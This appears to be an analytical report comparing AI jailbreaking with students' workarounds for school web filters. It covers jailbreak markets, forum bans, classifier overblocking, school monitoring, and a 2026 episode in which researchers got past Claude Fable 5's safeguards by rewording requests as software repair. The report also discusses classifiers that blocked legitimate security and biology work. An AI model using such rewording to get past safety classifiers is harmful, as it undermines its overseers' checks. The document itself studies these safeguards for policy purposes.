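Users often had a simpler motive, which was to get something the model had refused them. In the WildChat data, one of the filters classed 89% of toxic user messages as sexual. Judging by their names, three of the seven prominent jailbreaks were for writing erotica, and those three account for about two-thirds of the recorded uses. Like students trying to reach a games site, these users want the blocked material for themselves, and many would presumably lose interest if getting it took an evening's work.

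Criminals have more to gain from jailbreaks and can spend more on them. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes an underground market in 2026 that sells jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, cheap accounts on AI services and subscriptions to models made for criminal use. Other users have political motives. According to GNET, which studies extremists' use of technology, "sovereign citizens", who deny that ordinary laws bind them, have exchanged prompts on X and Telegram and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

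School proxies never had a market like this one. A student could sell a proxy address to a classmate, but most addresses were free and the buyer only wanted to play a game. An AI jailbreak that saves a criminal a week's work may be worth a lot of money, which gives skilled finders a reason to keep working after the novelty wears off.

Some determined users don't need a finder. Students in 2010 could use a mobile phone, which NetFamilyNews called the ultimate workaround. ReliaQuest reports that some criminals are now switching to open-weight models with fewer safeguards.

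### Different platforms for different jobs

By 2026, jailbreaking had become a division of labour across several platforms, according to a report by Open Measures, a service that tracks online threats. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises its findings:

- People discover jailbreaking tactics and tools on the message board 4chan.
- They develop new methods together on Discord.
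- Sellers offer their products on the messaging service Telegram.
- Posts on X promote the work and often link to Discord.

The account of X's role, as the report's author told IT Brew, is more an interpretation than a finding from data. The roles also overlap, since people have shared and discussed jailbreaks on all of these platforms. But the general pattern fits other evidence. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 jailbreaks and similar weaknesses from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit and 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub.

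Someone who reads a post on X can follow a link to a group that already has a working method, or pay a seller for one, without learning anything about how models refuse requests. No single platform can stop the spread, because if Discord closed a server, the people who had learned its methods could still sell them elsewhere.

### Reddit closes its largest jailbreak forum

The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that members received no warning. Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with normal use of the site. Some users suspected that Reddit wanted to protect its agreements to supply data to AI companies, but they had no direct evidence.

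Other platforms were also becoming less tolerant of jailbreaking. X had announced terms, effective January 15, 2026, that prohibited it and allowed X to close violators' accounts. GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb said this looked coordinated, though three companies could easily have reached similar decisions separately.

PiunikaWeb reported within hours that Discord servers were filling up with former Reddit users, and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single owner who can remove them. This is useful evidence of where members went on the first day, but not in the following months.

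Later reports show that jailbreak sharing continued. The Bitsight research that Stevens describes found it on forums, GitHub and Telegram, and in direct messages and marketplace-style conversations. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes people on hidden parts of the web discussing alleged jailbreaks for the Claude models that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. But both companies were looking for threats wherever they appeared, and didn't follow the forum's former members. Sharing on these platforms could have grown even without the ban.

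Most likely, the active contributors moved to other platforms and many of the readers didn't. If so, the ban reduced the audience much more than the number of finders. Contributors already had contacts elsewhere, and several of JailbreakHub's most persistent accounts had posted on more than one platform. A casual reader who had seen the forum in a Reddit feed would have had to look for a replacement. No count of the people who moved is available to test this.

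### Does closing public channels help?

The number of times people use a jailbreak before the company repairs it is roughly:

total uses = uses per day × days until repair

Closing a public forum should reduce the number of people who use a jailbreak each day. It may also make the jailbreak last longer, because the company takes longer to hear about a method that people share privately. For example, a public jailbreak that is used 500 times a day and repaired after four days is used 2,000 times in total. A private one used 20 times a day reaches the same total if it lasts 100 days, so closing the forum would not reduce use. If the private jailbreak lasted only 40 days, closing the forum would cut the total to 800.

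Closure probably reduces casual use a good deal. The Harvard study found that people searched for general terms and used the simple tools that came up, so removing the obvious results should stop many of them. Schools have good reason to want this, because their main concern is how many students are off task, and an invitation-only group reaches fewer students than a public list.

Limited evidence suggests that private methods last longer. One of JailbreakHub's larger clusters of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, since members had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. When OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most jailbreaks, three of the less popular prompts in the researchers' sample still worked more than 80% of the time. Two of those came from Discord, but three prompts are too few to show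 that secrecy protected them.

Public sharing helps defenders only if they respond to it. In 2023, publicly available prompts kept working from March until at least June. Repairs can now be much faster, as Sangfor's are, so a finder who posts a jailbreak publicly may lose it almost immediately. A forum is more valuable to a company that can repair jailbreaks quickly than to one that leaves known techniques working. FAR.AI's tests suggest that known techniques still worked on Google's and xAI's models in July 2026, so for those models an open forum probably helped attackers more than defenders.

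AI companies also depend less on forums than filter makers did, because their own records contain the jailbreaks people use, regardless of where people learned them. In its September report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes disrupting criminal activity on its service and using what it learned in each case to strengthen its safeguards. But a method can already have done harm by the time it appears in the records, and a private group that uses it sparingly may go unnoticed.

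Outside researchers lose more, because they can't see those records. FAR.AI and Piet and colleagues both relied largely on publicly shared jailbreaks. If finders stop posting in public, researchers will have fewer realistic attacks for checking a company's statements about its safeguards, and smaller developers will have fewer examples to learn from.

A company's staff could still find some groups that move to Discord. Shen and colleagues found their six servers through a public directory and joined them by invitation. But this approach misses groups that don't advertise. Gasmi and colleagues rated none of their 198 examples as high risk and thought that the most serious methods probably stayed in private or criminal forums. Such methods may instead be rare, and public data can't show which explanation is right.

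An AI company worried about weapons should focus on stopping committed attackers rather than on minimising the total number of times a jailbreak is used. Closing a forum mainly keeps out people who would have tried a prompt once for fun, while a committed attacker will look for a private group or pay a seller. The closure may also scatter hobbyists who published weaknesses for free. Companies can attract some of them by paying for reports, as Anthropic does, though the reward has to compete with what a criminal buyer would offer for the same jailbreak.

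## What blocking costs legitimate users

People often confuse two measures of overblocking, which is the blocking of legitimate material or requests. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a filter blocks. The other measure is the share of blocked requests that were legitimate. A filter can have a very low false positive rate even when nearly all the requests it blocks are legitimate.

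Overblocking can be a mistake, as when a crude keyword filter blocks a medical page, but it can also be a choice. If a school blocks all video sites and a student can't open a physics lesson, the filter is working as the school set it. AI companies also choose to block some requests they expect to be harmless, because harmful requests can look much the same.

### Why stricter filters block more harmless requests

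A classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the company blocks everything above some threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about the lethal dose of a drug. An attacker who disguises a harmful request lowers its score and moves it further into the overlap. The company can lower the threshold to catch the disguised request, but this also blocks every harmless request that scores between the new threshold and the old one.

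Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate ones, so a single block is weak evidence that the user meant harm. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic reported for the final version of its newer classifiers, it would still block about 500 harmless requests, or about five for every harmful one it blocked.

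Now suppose attackers start disguising their requests. For simplicity, assume each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. In the example so far, the centres of the two curves are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If disguises reduce that distance to 3, the classifier catches only 75 of the 100 harmful requests at the old threshold. The company can catch more by lowering the threshold.

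| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75 | 10,000 | |
| Lower | 90 | 43,000 | 2,200 |
| Lower still | 95 | 88,000 | 9,000 |
| Low enough to catch 99% again | 99 | 250,000 | 41,000 |

To catch 99% of harmful requests again, the company has to block a quarter of all harmless ones. The numbers are invented and real scores are messier, but when the groups overlap like this, catching each additional harmful request means blocking more harmless ones than the last. The company can avoid this by building a classifier that better separates the two groups, as Anthropic did with its exchange classifier, but that takes much longer than lowering a threshold.

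In schools, by contrast, forbidden requests are common. In the Western Australian school whose logs Turner studied, about a tenth of student requests were for listed sites. At that rate, a filter with the same 99% accuracy would block about 11 forbidden requests for every legitimate one. So if a school's filter often blocks legitimate pages, the main reason is probably what the school has chosen to forbid.

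### Homework, news and suicide prevention

The Markup asked 26 American school districts for records of what their filters blocked. Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied them, and nearly all the others refused, citing cybersecurity. Thirteen of the 16 included the category of each block. Pornography and nudity were not among the ten most-blocked categories in any of these districts, and they reached the top 20 in only two.

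Many of the blocked pages were useful for schoolwork. In Rockwood, Missouri, an elementary school student couldn't open a picture of the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner for a writing assignment, and a high school junior couldn't read analyses of the *Odyssey*. Forsyth County, Georgia, blocks fewer categories than most, but its filter still blocked videos about Picasso's life and his painting *Guernica*. In the only two days of records that Fort Worth, Texas, released, its filter blocked search engines more than 4,500 times, education sites about 3,800 times and news sites 648 times.

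Rockwood also blocked middle school students from The Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention services for LGBTQ+ young people, even though one teacher had its poster on the classroom wall. The district had blocked a category called "human sexuality", where the filter's maker puts support and information sites for LGBTQ+ people. Two other filter makers, iboss and Lightspeed, had removed similar categories after a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union. In Katy, Texas, student Cameron Samuels challenged the same category, and the school board unblocked it for high schools but not for younger students.

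The officials who ran the filters in Rockwood and in Manatee County, Florida, said their policy was to block any category without a clear educational purpose. Districts can't easily check what they are blocking, because filter makers treat the full contents of their categories as trade secrets. Districts also have a reason to block more, because they can lose the federal discount for blocking too little but face no legal penalty for blocking too much. Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal a block, and three more accepted requests only through teachers.

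The records have some limits as evidence of harm to students. Manatee's filter blocked Google Scholar, dictionaries and several news outlets, but the district's technology chief told The Markup that many of these sites were blocked only for guests on the network. He also thought modern filters sorted sites well, and pointed out that few teachers asked him to unblock anything. The reporters' interviews suggest another explanation, that many students and teachers had given up asking or didn't know they could.

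Wired obtained records from Albuquerque's public schools. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's summary of Wired's findings, the schools' filter blocked students from news sites nearly 40,000 times between January 2022 and August 2023. That is about 2,000 blocks a month, which may be a small share of what students read. The examples are better evidence than the total, because it is hard to think of a reason for blocking them. They include a Washington Post article on the history of apple pie and a Time report on the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The foundation suspected that the word "gay" had triggered the second block, although the filter's maker said it used machine learning, not lists of forbidden words.

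In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, nearly three-quarters of students and 57% of teachers said that filters could make it harder to finish assignments. The share was 62% among teachers in high-poverty schools and 50% among those in other schools. Students without internet at home also have the fewest other ways to reach a blocked page.

### Do blocked students turn to workarounds?

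Overblocking could plausibly lead honest students to use workarounds, and there are individual cases of this. Brooke O'Dell, a student in Rockwood, told The Markup that when she hit blocks while writing about *Jane Eyre*, she opened the page on her phone using her own mobile data, then sent herself the file or copied the text into a document she could open on her school laptop. Maya Perez, a senior in Fort Worth, read about abortion access on her phone and typed her notes into the computer. Another Rockwood student used her phone for much of her research on trans rights.

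School staff have worked around filters too. In a follow-up article, The Markup describes an athletic trainer in Washington, D.C., who needed suicide prevention material for a student and had to keep rewording her searches until one got through. She also waited until she was home to look at students' hospital scans. Others gave up, including Elizabeth Tyree, a West Texas teacher who wanted her class to compare Emily Dickinson's letters with her poems. Her district blocked the Internet Archive, the only free online source of the letters she could find. It refused to unblock the site because it also hosts adult material, so Tyree changed the whole project.

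These cases are good evidence that overblocking causes some workarounds, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the reporters were looking for people with complaints about filters. Most of the students they described also used a phone, which weakens the school's defences much less than a proxy does, because it leaves the filter on the school's own computers untouched. None of the students mentioned later using a proxy for games, though one who learned to use a proxy for homework easily could.

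There is less evidence for the wider claims. Nancy Willard, who urged Congress in 2000 not to require filters, told The Markup that filters don't work because students find ways around them. That claim is about how often students succeed and doesn't explain why they try. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that most teachers see workarounds and that most also see filters obstructing schoolwork, but both could be true even if students used every workaround to play games. People who have described students' motives have mostly mentioned social networks, games and video.

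A better test would compare similar schools with strict and loose filters, or count workarounds before and after a district unblocks a category. Katy's decision to unblock a category for its high schools but not its lower grades would have been a good opportunity for such a test. Without one, the fairest conclusion is that overblocking gives some students a reason to use workarounds and many more a reason to work on their phones, but most workarounds would probably exist without it.

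### The release and withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, lost access to it because of a dispute over one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model to the public on June 9. The same day, it gave a small group of vetted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to keep those abilities from the public. If a classifier flagged a request, the service passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

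Anthropic set the classifiers to catch a band of requests that were probably harmless, which it called a "safety margin", and made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the company would block some harmless requests at first. The reasoning is the same as for lowering the threshold in the worked example, but the margin also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

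Blocking affected some users more than others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's estimate that the service switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that during his first tests the service sent routine work, such as responding to break-ins, to the weaker model. Both can be true, because security work could make up a small share of all sessions and still trigger most of the blocks.

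Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards by rewording a request to ask the model to repair software. Fable 5 identified several flaws in response, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

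At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, abroad or in the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script to detect the cutoff, and it received its last successful reply at about 9:58 p.m. (Willison, 2026). The shutdown was an extreme case of overblocking because American users, whom the order did not cover, also lost access, including the many who never asked about security.

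### The case for the order and the case against it

The government was concerned that foreign adversaries might get hold of the model's most dangerous abilities. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export of the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

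There is a reasonable argument for acting fast in such a case. Officials had a report that the safeguards had failed three days after release, and without them the model was exceptionally good at attacking software. Officials could not be sure that the first bypass was the worst one, and cutting off access, unlike an attack, can be reversed. But this argument would apply to almost any jailbreak of a powerful model, so anyone making it also has to explain how serious this one was.

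Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the bypass was not serious. The government's letter had given no details, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. It called the bypass narrow because it opened up one kind of behaviour, not a wide range of attacks, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading company. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

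After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop an attacker from getting that particular help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this outcome, and its tests covered only the flaws in the report, not what else a user might have obtained by the same method.

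Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, went further. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had not bypassed anything. They had asked for ordinary defensive work, since people who protect software constantly need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She predicted that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

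About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how much security staff valued the model, but it provides little evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

Anthropic and Moussouris agreed that the requests had done little harm but disagreed about whether a safeguard should have stopped them. Anthropic held that the bypass had reached a borderline task inside the safety margin, which the classifiers were supposed to block as a precaution. Moussouris thought the precaution itself was a mistake. The case is a clear example of the overlap problem, because a list of flaws to repair is also a list of flaws to attack, and a classifier can't determine from the request alone which use the person intends.

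Others questioned how the government had acted. Export-control specialists told reporters that the rules don't cover remote use of a model, which raised doubts about the department's authority. Senator Mark Warner suggested to CyberScoop that hostility to Anthropic might have played a part. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). These objections concern the process, and even a hasty decision could have been a response to a real danger. But the government has published no evidence that the bypass gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

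### What the repair cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

When Anthropic announced the return, it said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often. Soon afterwards, it published a list of what its classifiers were supposed to do with different kinds of security request.

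| Kind of request | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, but with legitimate uses | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk, but with harmful uses | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
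| Benign | Debugging, or repairing known flaws | Allow |

Debugging is in the last row, so by Anthropic's own standard the extra blocks on debugging were mistakes.

Moussouris said that her prediction had come true. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that attackers could use foreign or open-weight models while defenders had to use a weaker one whenever the classifier flagged a request. She wrote that most of the organisations in greatest need of help would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's admission supports her claim that defensive work slowed, but neither she nor the company measured by how much.

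Anthropic later reversed much of the overblocking, starting with biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and it had not yet built a classifier precise enough to pick out the dangerous questions. It said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the service then switched models for biology questions about 85% less often. People could ask about lab results or symptoms, but professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked.

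On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with changes that reduced security-related interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The July classifier had raised false positives above the launch level, so the later changes more than reversed that increase. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5, partly because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the more capable model.

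This improvement came partly from better classifiers and partly from a change in Anthropic's policy. Fable 5.1 lets any user ask it to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in finished programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Less than three months after the shutdown, the public could openly ask for much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained by rewording a request. This strongly supports the view that finding those flaws was not especially dangerous, though Anthropic continued to block requests to write exploits.

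The looser rules did not obviously weaken the defence. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all the examples of harmful security requests, and the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class it defines. But the examples were a fixed set, so catching them all is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform against attackers who adapt.

Customers gave Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His is only one account, but the incentive is easy to understand. A programmer tired of blocked requests can switch to another company's model without learning a jailbreak, much as a student with a phone can leave the school's network. Anthropic loses a sale when the programmer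 switches, but a school district loses nothing when a student finishes an essay on a phone, and it may never find out that the filter was in the way.

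## How schools added supervision to blocking

A filter's records show which pages it refused, but somebody has to watch the student to learn what they did next. In the United States, the duties to filter and to supervise began at the same time, and England's government has kept tightening its filtering rules while adding rules on supervision. This history doesn't fit well with the account people often give, that schools gave up on filters after students got past them and began to watch and teach instead.

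### The American law of 2000

A single clause of the *Children's Internet Protection Act* makes a school's E-Rate discount depend on both filtering and "monitoring the online activities of minors". Libraries must also filter to get the discount, but the Act does not require them to monitor anyone.

The Act doesn't define monitoring. *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (Laird and Venzke, 2021), a filing to the FCC from a group that campaigns for digital privacy, uses the Senate debate to show what the Act's supporters had in mind. Senator Patrick Leahy imagined screens in the main reading room of a school or library, with teachers and parents walking past and "looking over their shoulder". The Act also says schools need not track individual users. This was easy to reconcile with monitoring in 2000, when students used shared computers and an adult could see the screens without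 recording anything.

Most schools were already monitoring students' internet use. In the federal survey of 2001, teachers or other staff did so in 91% of the schools that controlled access, while 87% used filters. The 91% could include schools where a teacher only glanced round the room now and then, so it doesn't show how closely staff watched. Congress passed the Act more than two years before the Circumventor program appeared, and even longer before web proxies became popular with students, so those workarounds can't have been the reason for the duty to monitor.

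### A duty to teach

In 2008, Congress added a third duty through the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act. Schools that receive the discount must also teach students how to behave online, including how to interact with others on social networks and in chat rooms and how to recognise and respond to cyberbullying. The FCC wrote this duty into its rules in August 2011, in an order that the Federal Register (2011) published the next month. Schools first had to certify compliance for the funding year beginning July 1, 2012.

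This duty is light. The FCC declined to define "cyberbullying" or prescribe any lessons, reasoning that Congress wanted local authorities to decide such things. In guidance the following year, it explained that a school's policy only has to state that the school teaches the subject, though the school should keep some record of what it did. The certifications are therefore poor evidence of how much teaching took place.

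In one case in the 2011 order, teaching weakened the argument for blocking. An audit had found that a school violated the Act by letting students open Facebook and MySpace. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that although individual pages might be harmful to minors, treating whole sites as harmful would be inconsistent with a law about teaching children to behave well on them. USAC now lists filtering, monitoring and teaching as conditions of the discount.

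### The Byron Review

In Britain, the push for supervision came from a debate about child safety. In 2007, the government asked Tanya Byron, a clinical psychologist, to review the risks children face from the internet and video games. Her report, *Safer Children in a Digital World* (2008), set three aims: to reduce the amount of harmful material online, to restrict children's access to it, and to make children more resilient to whatever still reached them. Byron thought the third aim was necessary because no effort could make the internet completely safe. She compared the internet to a public swimming pool, where there are gates, signs, lifeguards and a shallow end, but adults also teach children to swim.

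Pools keep their gates after children learn to swim, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that schools should stop blocking. Byron's other comparison was with crossing a road, where a parent first holds the child's hand, then walks alongside, then watches from a distance, and finally lets the child cross alone. Supervision of this kind is meant to end, so its purpose differs from that of software that scans a student's messages until graduation.

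Byron wanted every school to have an acceptable use policy, agreed with parents and students and regularly reviewed. About 80% of primary schools and 90% of secondary schools already had one. But she found little evidence of how well schools taught online safety, and asked Ofsted, which inspects England's schools, to find out. In *Ten years since the Byron Review* (2018), the British children's charity NSPCC counted only 13 of her 38 recommendations as fully implemented, including the one that Ofsted should assess online safety when it inspects schools.

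### What Ofsted found in 35 schools

Between April and July 2009, Ofsted inspectors made one-day visits to 20 primary schools, 13 secondary schools, a special school and a pupil referral unit, which teaches children outside mainstream schools. They observed lessons and assemblies, talked to staff and pupils, and read the schools' documents. Their report, *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), rated online safety provision as outstanding in 5 of the 35 schools, good in 16, satisfactory in 13 and inadequate in one.

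Thirteen schools had "locked down" their systems, so that staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. (Ofsted did not say whether these were the 13 schools it rated satisfactory.) All five outstanding schools used "managed" systems, which block fewer sites and leave more of the judgement to pupils. The inspectors concluded that locked-down systems kept pupils safe at school but gave them too little practice in judging risks, which left them more vulnerable elsewhere. In two schools, older students complained that they often spent a long time on research only to find that the relevant sites were blocked.

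Much of what the inspectors praised was ordinary teaching. In the outstanding schools, all staff shared responsibility for online safety, and lessons built on what pupils had learned in earlier years. Three primary schools let children start the supervision themselves. A child who came across something unsuitable could activate a cartoon character that covered the screen, which gave them a chance to tell an adult. The best policies also spelled out penalties, usually a temporary ban from the school's computers.

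Ofsted recommended that schools move from locked-down to managed systems. Byron supported the recommendation a month later in *Do we have safer children in a digital world* (2010), a progress review for the education ministry, and wrote of "a growing acceptance" that simply blocking access did not keep children safe. She was asking for fewer blocked sites, and a managed system still has a filter, so her position comes close to the common story but doesn't match it.

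The 2023 edition of *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* still quoted Ofsted's finding to schools thirteen years later, although the evidence for it was only suggestive. If the type of system had made no difference to the ratings, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the five outstanding schools were among the 13 with locked-down systems. Ofsted had also left out schools that it had judged inadequate at their last full inspection, so the sample probably had a smaller share of badly run schools than the country as a whole.

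The ratings were the inspectors' own judgements, which matters more than the size of the sample. An inspector who believes that pupils should learn to manage risk will tend to give a lower rating to a school that manages it for them, so part of the link between ratings and systems may come from the inspectors' standards. The survey also did not test what caused the link, and a well-run school with good lessons may simply feel safer unblocking sites. The inspectors did not measure what pupils did at home, where any extra vulnerability ought to have shown up. Similarly, 26 schools told Ofsted that staff training had made pupils safer, but few could offer evidence.

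### England requires both

In 2015, guidance under the government's counter-terrorism programme told schools in England to have appropriate filtering against extremist material. Since 2016, the main statutory guidance on child protection has required schools to have both filters and monitoring, while warning them against overblocking. The Department for Education published detailed standards for filtering and monitoring in March 2023.

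The department's current standard describes filtering as preventative and monitoring as reactive, since monitoring doesn't stop students from seeing anything. All staff must watch students who are using devices in the same room, and a school can add monitoring software if its risk review shows a need for it. At a minimum, the school's plan should provide for weekly incident reports and immediate reports of anything serious. These go to the designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, who works with the technicians but has a separate role.

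The section on filters is at least as strict. Filters should block VPNs, proxies and other ways around them, and nobody at the school, including the system administrator, can be allowed to switch off the national lists of illegal sites. Yet a filter should not prevent students from learning to judge risks for themselves, which was Ofsted's complaint about locked-down systems. The standard leaves each school to decide how to satisfy both requirements. According to *Updates*, its log of changes, the department added to the technical requirements for filters in 2026, which suggests that the government still expected English schools to keep blocking sites.

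### From looking over shoulders to software

American schools expanded supervision mainly by buying software, as they sent more laptops home with students. Laird and Venzke report that the share of schools giving every student a device to use at home rose from 30% before the pandemic to 68% by early 2021. *Students Are Viewing Porn at School. How Educators Can Stop Them* (Klein, 2023) cites an Education Week survey with a similar result. About two-thirds of educators recalled that their schools had a device for every middle and high school student before the pandemic, and 90% said so in March 2021. For elementary schools, the figure rose from 42% to 84%.

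One kind of software lets teachers supervise children who are at home by showing each student's screen. The version that Chicago's schools used also let teachers open and block websites on a student's laptop, look through the browsing history and start a video call. Another kind scans what students write or search for and alerts an adult to signs of danger. Minneapolis spent $355,000 on a product of this type, which scanned students' emails, chat messages and files.

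Some filters now also alert officials when a student tries to open a blocked site. Klein describes two districts that use such filters, in Tennessee and New Jersey. Chris Smallen, who ran technology for the Tennessee district, said that seeing what students were after helped staff "get a step ahead of them". This supervision improves the blocking because each attempt shows the district what it may need to block next.

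*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), guidance from the UK Safer Internet Centre, compares the main methods and their weaknesses.

| Method | What the school learns | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching in person | What is on the screens in the room | Takes many staff; works badly with large groups and mobile devices; students change what is on the screen when an adult approaches |
| Reading the filter's logs | Which sites and searches each user tried | Reports are hard to interpret, and somebody has to read them regularly |
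| Software that alerts the school | Possible signs of harm, found through keywords and other indicators | Staff must have the time and training to judge a large number of alerts |
| Software with an outside company reviewing alerts | The alerts that the company considers serious | The school depends on the company's staff, its automation and the terms of its contract |

Nobody read the logs at the Western Australian school that Turner studied, so it lacked what the second row describes. Software can collect the records cheaply, but they provide no supervision until a school pays someone to read them.

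### Why supervision grew

Schools added supervision partly because students were getting around the filters. The British guidance lists filter bypass tools among the things monitoring should detect, and American advice from 2014 recommended using usage records to enforce the rules on proxies. But workarounds can also push a school from supervision to blocking, as happened with Huck, the network administrator who gave up catching individual students and blocked the word "proxy". Dealing with students one at a time takes staff hours for each of them, while a new blocking rule applies to everybody at once.

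Child protection explains more of the added supervision, especially in England. Most of the incidents that schools described to Ofsted's inspectors involved instant messaging. In one primary school, two pupils received unpleasant messages, and the school found that some children had been giving others their passwords. The messages came through a service the children could use, so better blocking of proxies would have made no difference. The school treated the incident as bullying, talked to the class about passwords, and taught the children how easily people misread written messages. Suicide prevention is similar. A student who writes about suicide in a school document has not evaded anything, and the school wants to find that student to help.

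The spread of take-home devices is the explanation that best fits when American schools added supervision. Schools had been legally required to monitor students' internet use for two decades, but many more needed a way to do it remotely once a whole year group was studying from home.

Both legal concerns and vendors' products led schools to add monitoring to blocking. In interviews with the Center for Democracy & Technology, school technology leaders said they had adopted broad monitoring software partly because they believed the Children's Internet Protection Act required it, according to *CDT Calls for Congress to Clarify the Privacy Impacts of CIPA*. The center considers this a misreading. It campaigns against such software, so it has an interest in a narrow reading, but a section of the Act supports its view by ruling out any duty to track individuals. Companies such as Securly, which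 already sold schools their filters, also sold software that scans emails and documents, so a district that felt obliged to monitor could buy the software from its existing supplier. The interviews don't show how much of the belief came from salespeople.

Most of the official documents justify supervision by dangers such as bullying and suicide. Schools would need supervision against these even with a perfect filter, because the danger is in what students write, not in the sites they reach. If workarounds had been the main cause, supervision should have grown most where filters failed most often. The evidence is too thin to estimate how much each cause contributed, but workarounds were probably a minor cause for alert software and a larger one for software that shows teachers their students' screens, since teachers use it to catch games and videos in class.

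### Does monitoring work?

The evidence that monitoring software works is weak. Laird and Venzke wrote in 2021 that there was little evidence it was effective. In 2023, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, interviewed school staff about software that looks for suicide risk. Some staff described students they had helped because of an alert and might otherwise have missed. But the researchers found hardly any studies of how accurate the software was or whether it reduced harm. Such studies would be hard to do, because suicide is rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert. Securly has said that its products help prevent school shootings, but critics have objected that it has not published enough data to support this.

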